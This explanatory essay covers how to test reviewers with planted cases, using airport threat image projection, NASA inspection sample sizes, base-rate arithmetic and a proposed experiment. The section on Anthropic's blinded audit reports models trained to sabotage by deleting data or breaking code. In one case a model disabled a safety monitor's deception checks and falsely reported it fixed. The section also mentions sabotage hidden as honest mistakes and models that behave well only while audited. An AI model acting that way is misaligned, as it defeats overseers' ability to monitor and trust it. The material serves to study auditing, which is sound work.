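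The reviewers read only 15 of the 40 cases. They recognised the harm in 9, stopped 8 of those, and dismissed the other 6. Perfect reviewers would still have stopped only 15 of the 40, so this company would gain more by changing how it selects cases for review than by improving its reviewers' judgement.

The share of cases stopped is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so small losses compound. An arrangement that keeps 90% of cases at each of the five stages stops only 59% of them.

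### Projected threats in airport screening

Airports have run seeded tests for years. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

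The best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

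But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones. A high score on seeded cases therefore doesn't measure how much real harm reviewers catch. It is more useful for comparing reviewers or time periods.

Part of the gap may come from projections that look artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything around it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 projected images, about one in six of which had such a flaw. The effect was small. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Reviewers might recognize a test more easily in business records, for instance if the planted supplier had no earlier orders.

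Seeded cases can show whether a company's arrangement works, but they are a poor way to rank its reviewers, because comparing individuals takes many cases. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. A reviewer who received one seeded case a month would need more than eight years to reach 100.

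The airport's data did not provide a usable false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues warn against dropping covert tests. Projections test only how screeners read X-ray images, and a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection in it.

Projections also change the performance they are used to measure. The airport put them in 2.9% of bags, partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, so screeners saw far more threats than they otherwise would have. A company's reviewers who did well while receiving regular seeded cases might do worse once the cases stopped.

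### Why 29 cases

Suppose reviewers miss a share m of harmful cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that they catch all n seeded cases is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

To conclude at the 5% level that reviewers' miss rate is below 10%, a company needs them to catch 29 out of 29 seeded cases. If the miss rate were 10%, they would have a 4.7% chance of catching all 29, compared with a 5.2% chance of catching 28 out of 28. If reviewers miss one case, the company needs 46 cases to reach the same conclusion.

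| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

NASA uses the same figure for people who inspect spacecraft parts for cracks. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one standard test of an inspector and method together, which requires at least 29 flawed specimens. The test also requires unflawed specimens, because otherwise an inspector who called everything flawed would score 100%. A company needs its harmless look-alikes for the same reason. If reviewers raised no false alarms on 29 of them, that would show only that the false positive rate on look-alikes is below 10%.

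Good reviewers often fail this test. Reviewers who miss 5% of cases on average have only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a company that fails should be careful about concluding that its reviewers are bad. It also can't keep adding cases until the result looks better, because the calculation assumes that the company chose the number of cases in advance.

The NASA test also covers only one size of flaw. Similarly, testing reviewers on twenty-nine versions of the supplier fraud would give evidence only about how well they catch supplier frauds, and that evidence would be weaker if one reviewer handled all twenty-nine and learned the pattern.

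### How the base rate affects the test

At a realistic base rate, reaching 29 cases takes a long time. The four reviewers in the staffing example read 72 cases a day:

| Harmful share of what they read | Cases they must read | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 58 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29,000 | 403 |

Reviewers at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week. If one of those were a seeded case, they would need 29 weeks to review 29 seeded cases, and even at that rate 2% of their reading would be planted.

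The one-day test overstates how well reviewers detect harm. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues likewise missed far fewer cancers in a session where half the cases showed cancer than in normal work. All six who read the cases in that session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those seven were visible. They also knew that the session was a study, which may explain some of the improvement. If reviewers' detection rates differed as much as the radiologists' did, a company could report 88% from the test and get 70% in practice.

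To run their test within normal work, Evans and colleagues accepted that their planted cases would raise the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. They judged this change too small to affect the result. The test took nine months.

A company can save time by testing the stages separately. It can send thousands of seeded cases through logging, joining and selection, and remove nearly all of them before anyone reads them. Only the few that go on to reviewers need to arrive slowly. But these must be typical of the cases that survive selection, or multiplying the stages' results will give the wrong overall detection rate.

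### Anthropic's blinded audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a seeded test that included a person. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An auditor had to pick these out of five models, two of which were benign.

An automated auditing agent first put the models through test situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Then a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

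On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had scored nearly all of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its summaries and averages hid them among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. He had two hours, or about 3.4 seconds per transcript, so he relied on the scores to decide what to read.

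The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign models misbehaved more than the ones Anthropic releases. If the saboteurs had been compared with a released model, their average scores would have been enough to identify them. But the test included only three saboteurs, and by the formula above, catching all three rules out only miss rates above about 63%.

The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. One was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, but it switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported the problem fixed. A single transcript proves that sabotage, so the researcher only had to find and read it. The supplier fraud can't be proved from any one transcript, and reading the highest-scoring records would lead the auditor away from the four that matter.

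Treutlein and colleagues say more study is needed of sabotage that is subtle, hidden, or carried out by a model that knows it is being tested. If a model did only slightly worse work, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, they expect that auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which they had not seen their automated auditors do effectively. A model that recognised the audit could behave well until it was over. A scheme that needs three weeks of ordinary office work might never develop in a short test.

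### Concentrated or spread out

None of the tests described so far showed the same reviewers the same harm in both concentrated and spread-out form. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many misses happened because the harm was spread out and how many because reviewers didn't understand the fraud.

The testers would write each case in two versions. In the concentrated version, the four supplier records appear together in one sitting. In the spread-out version, they appear on days 2, 9, 16 and 19 in the logs of four services. The wording, the amount of unrelated activity and the total reading time stay the same. Each reviewer sees half of the cases in the concentrated version and the other half in the spread-out version, so differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel out. The testers would also write harmless look-alikes in both versions.

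If reviewers catch a share p₁ of the concentrated cases and p₂ of the spread-out ones, the number of readings needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

To distinguish a 70% detection rate from a 50% one, the testers need about 90 readings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, if the readings are independent. If one case in ten is harmful and each case takes 20 minutes, that means 1,800 cases and 600 hours of reading. If one in 100 is harmful, it means 6,000 hours. The higher base rate would make reviewers look better on both versions, so the difference between the two detection rates would be more reliable than either rate alone.

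Two more versions could separate the effect of time from the effect of services. One would spread the records over three weeks in a single log, and the other would put them in four logs on the same day. If reviewers missed the concentrated cases almost as often as the others, joining the records would help little, and the company would do better to teach its reviewers how such frauds work. If they missed mainly the spread-out cases, the testers could give other reviewers the same records grouped by supplier and measure how many fewer cases they miss.
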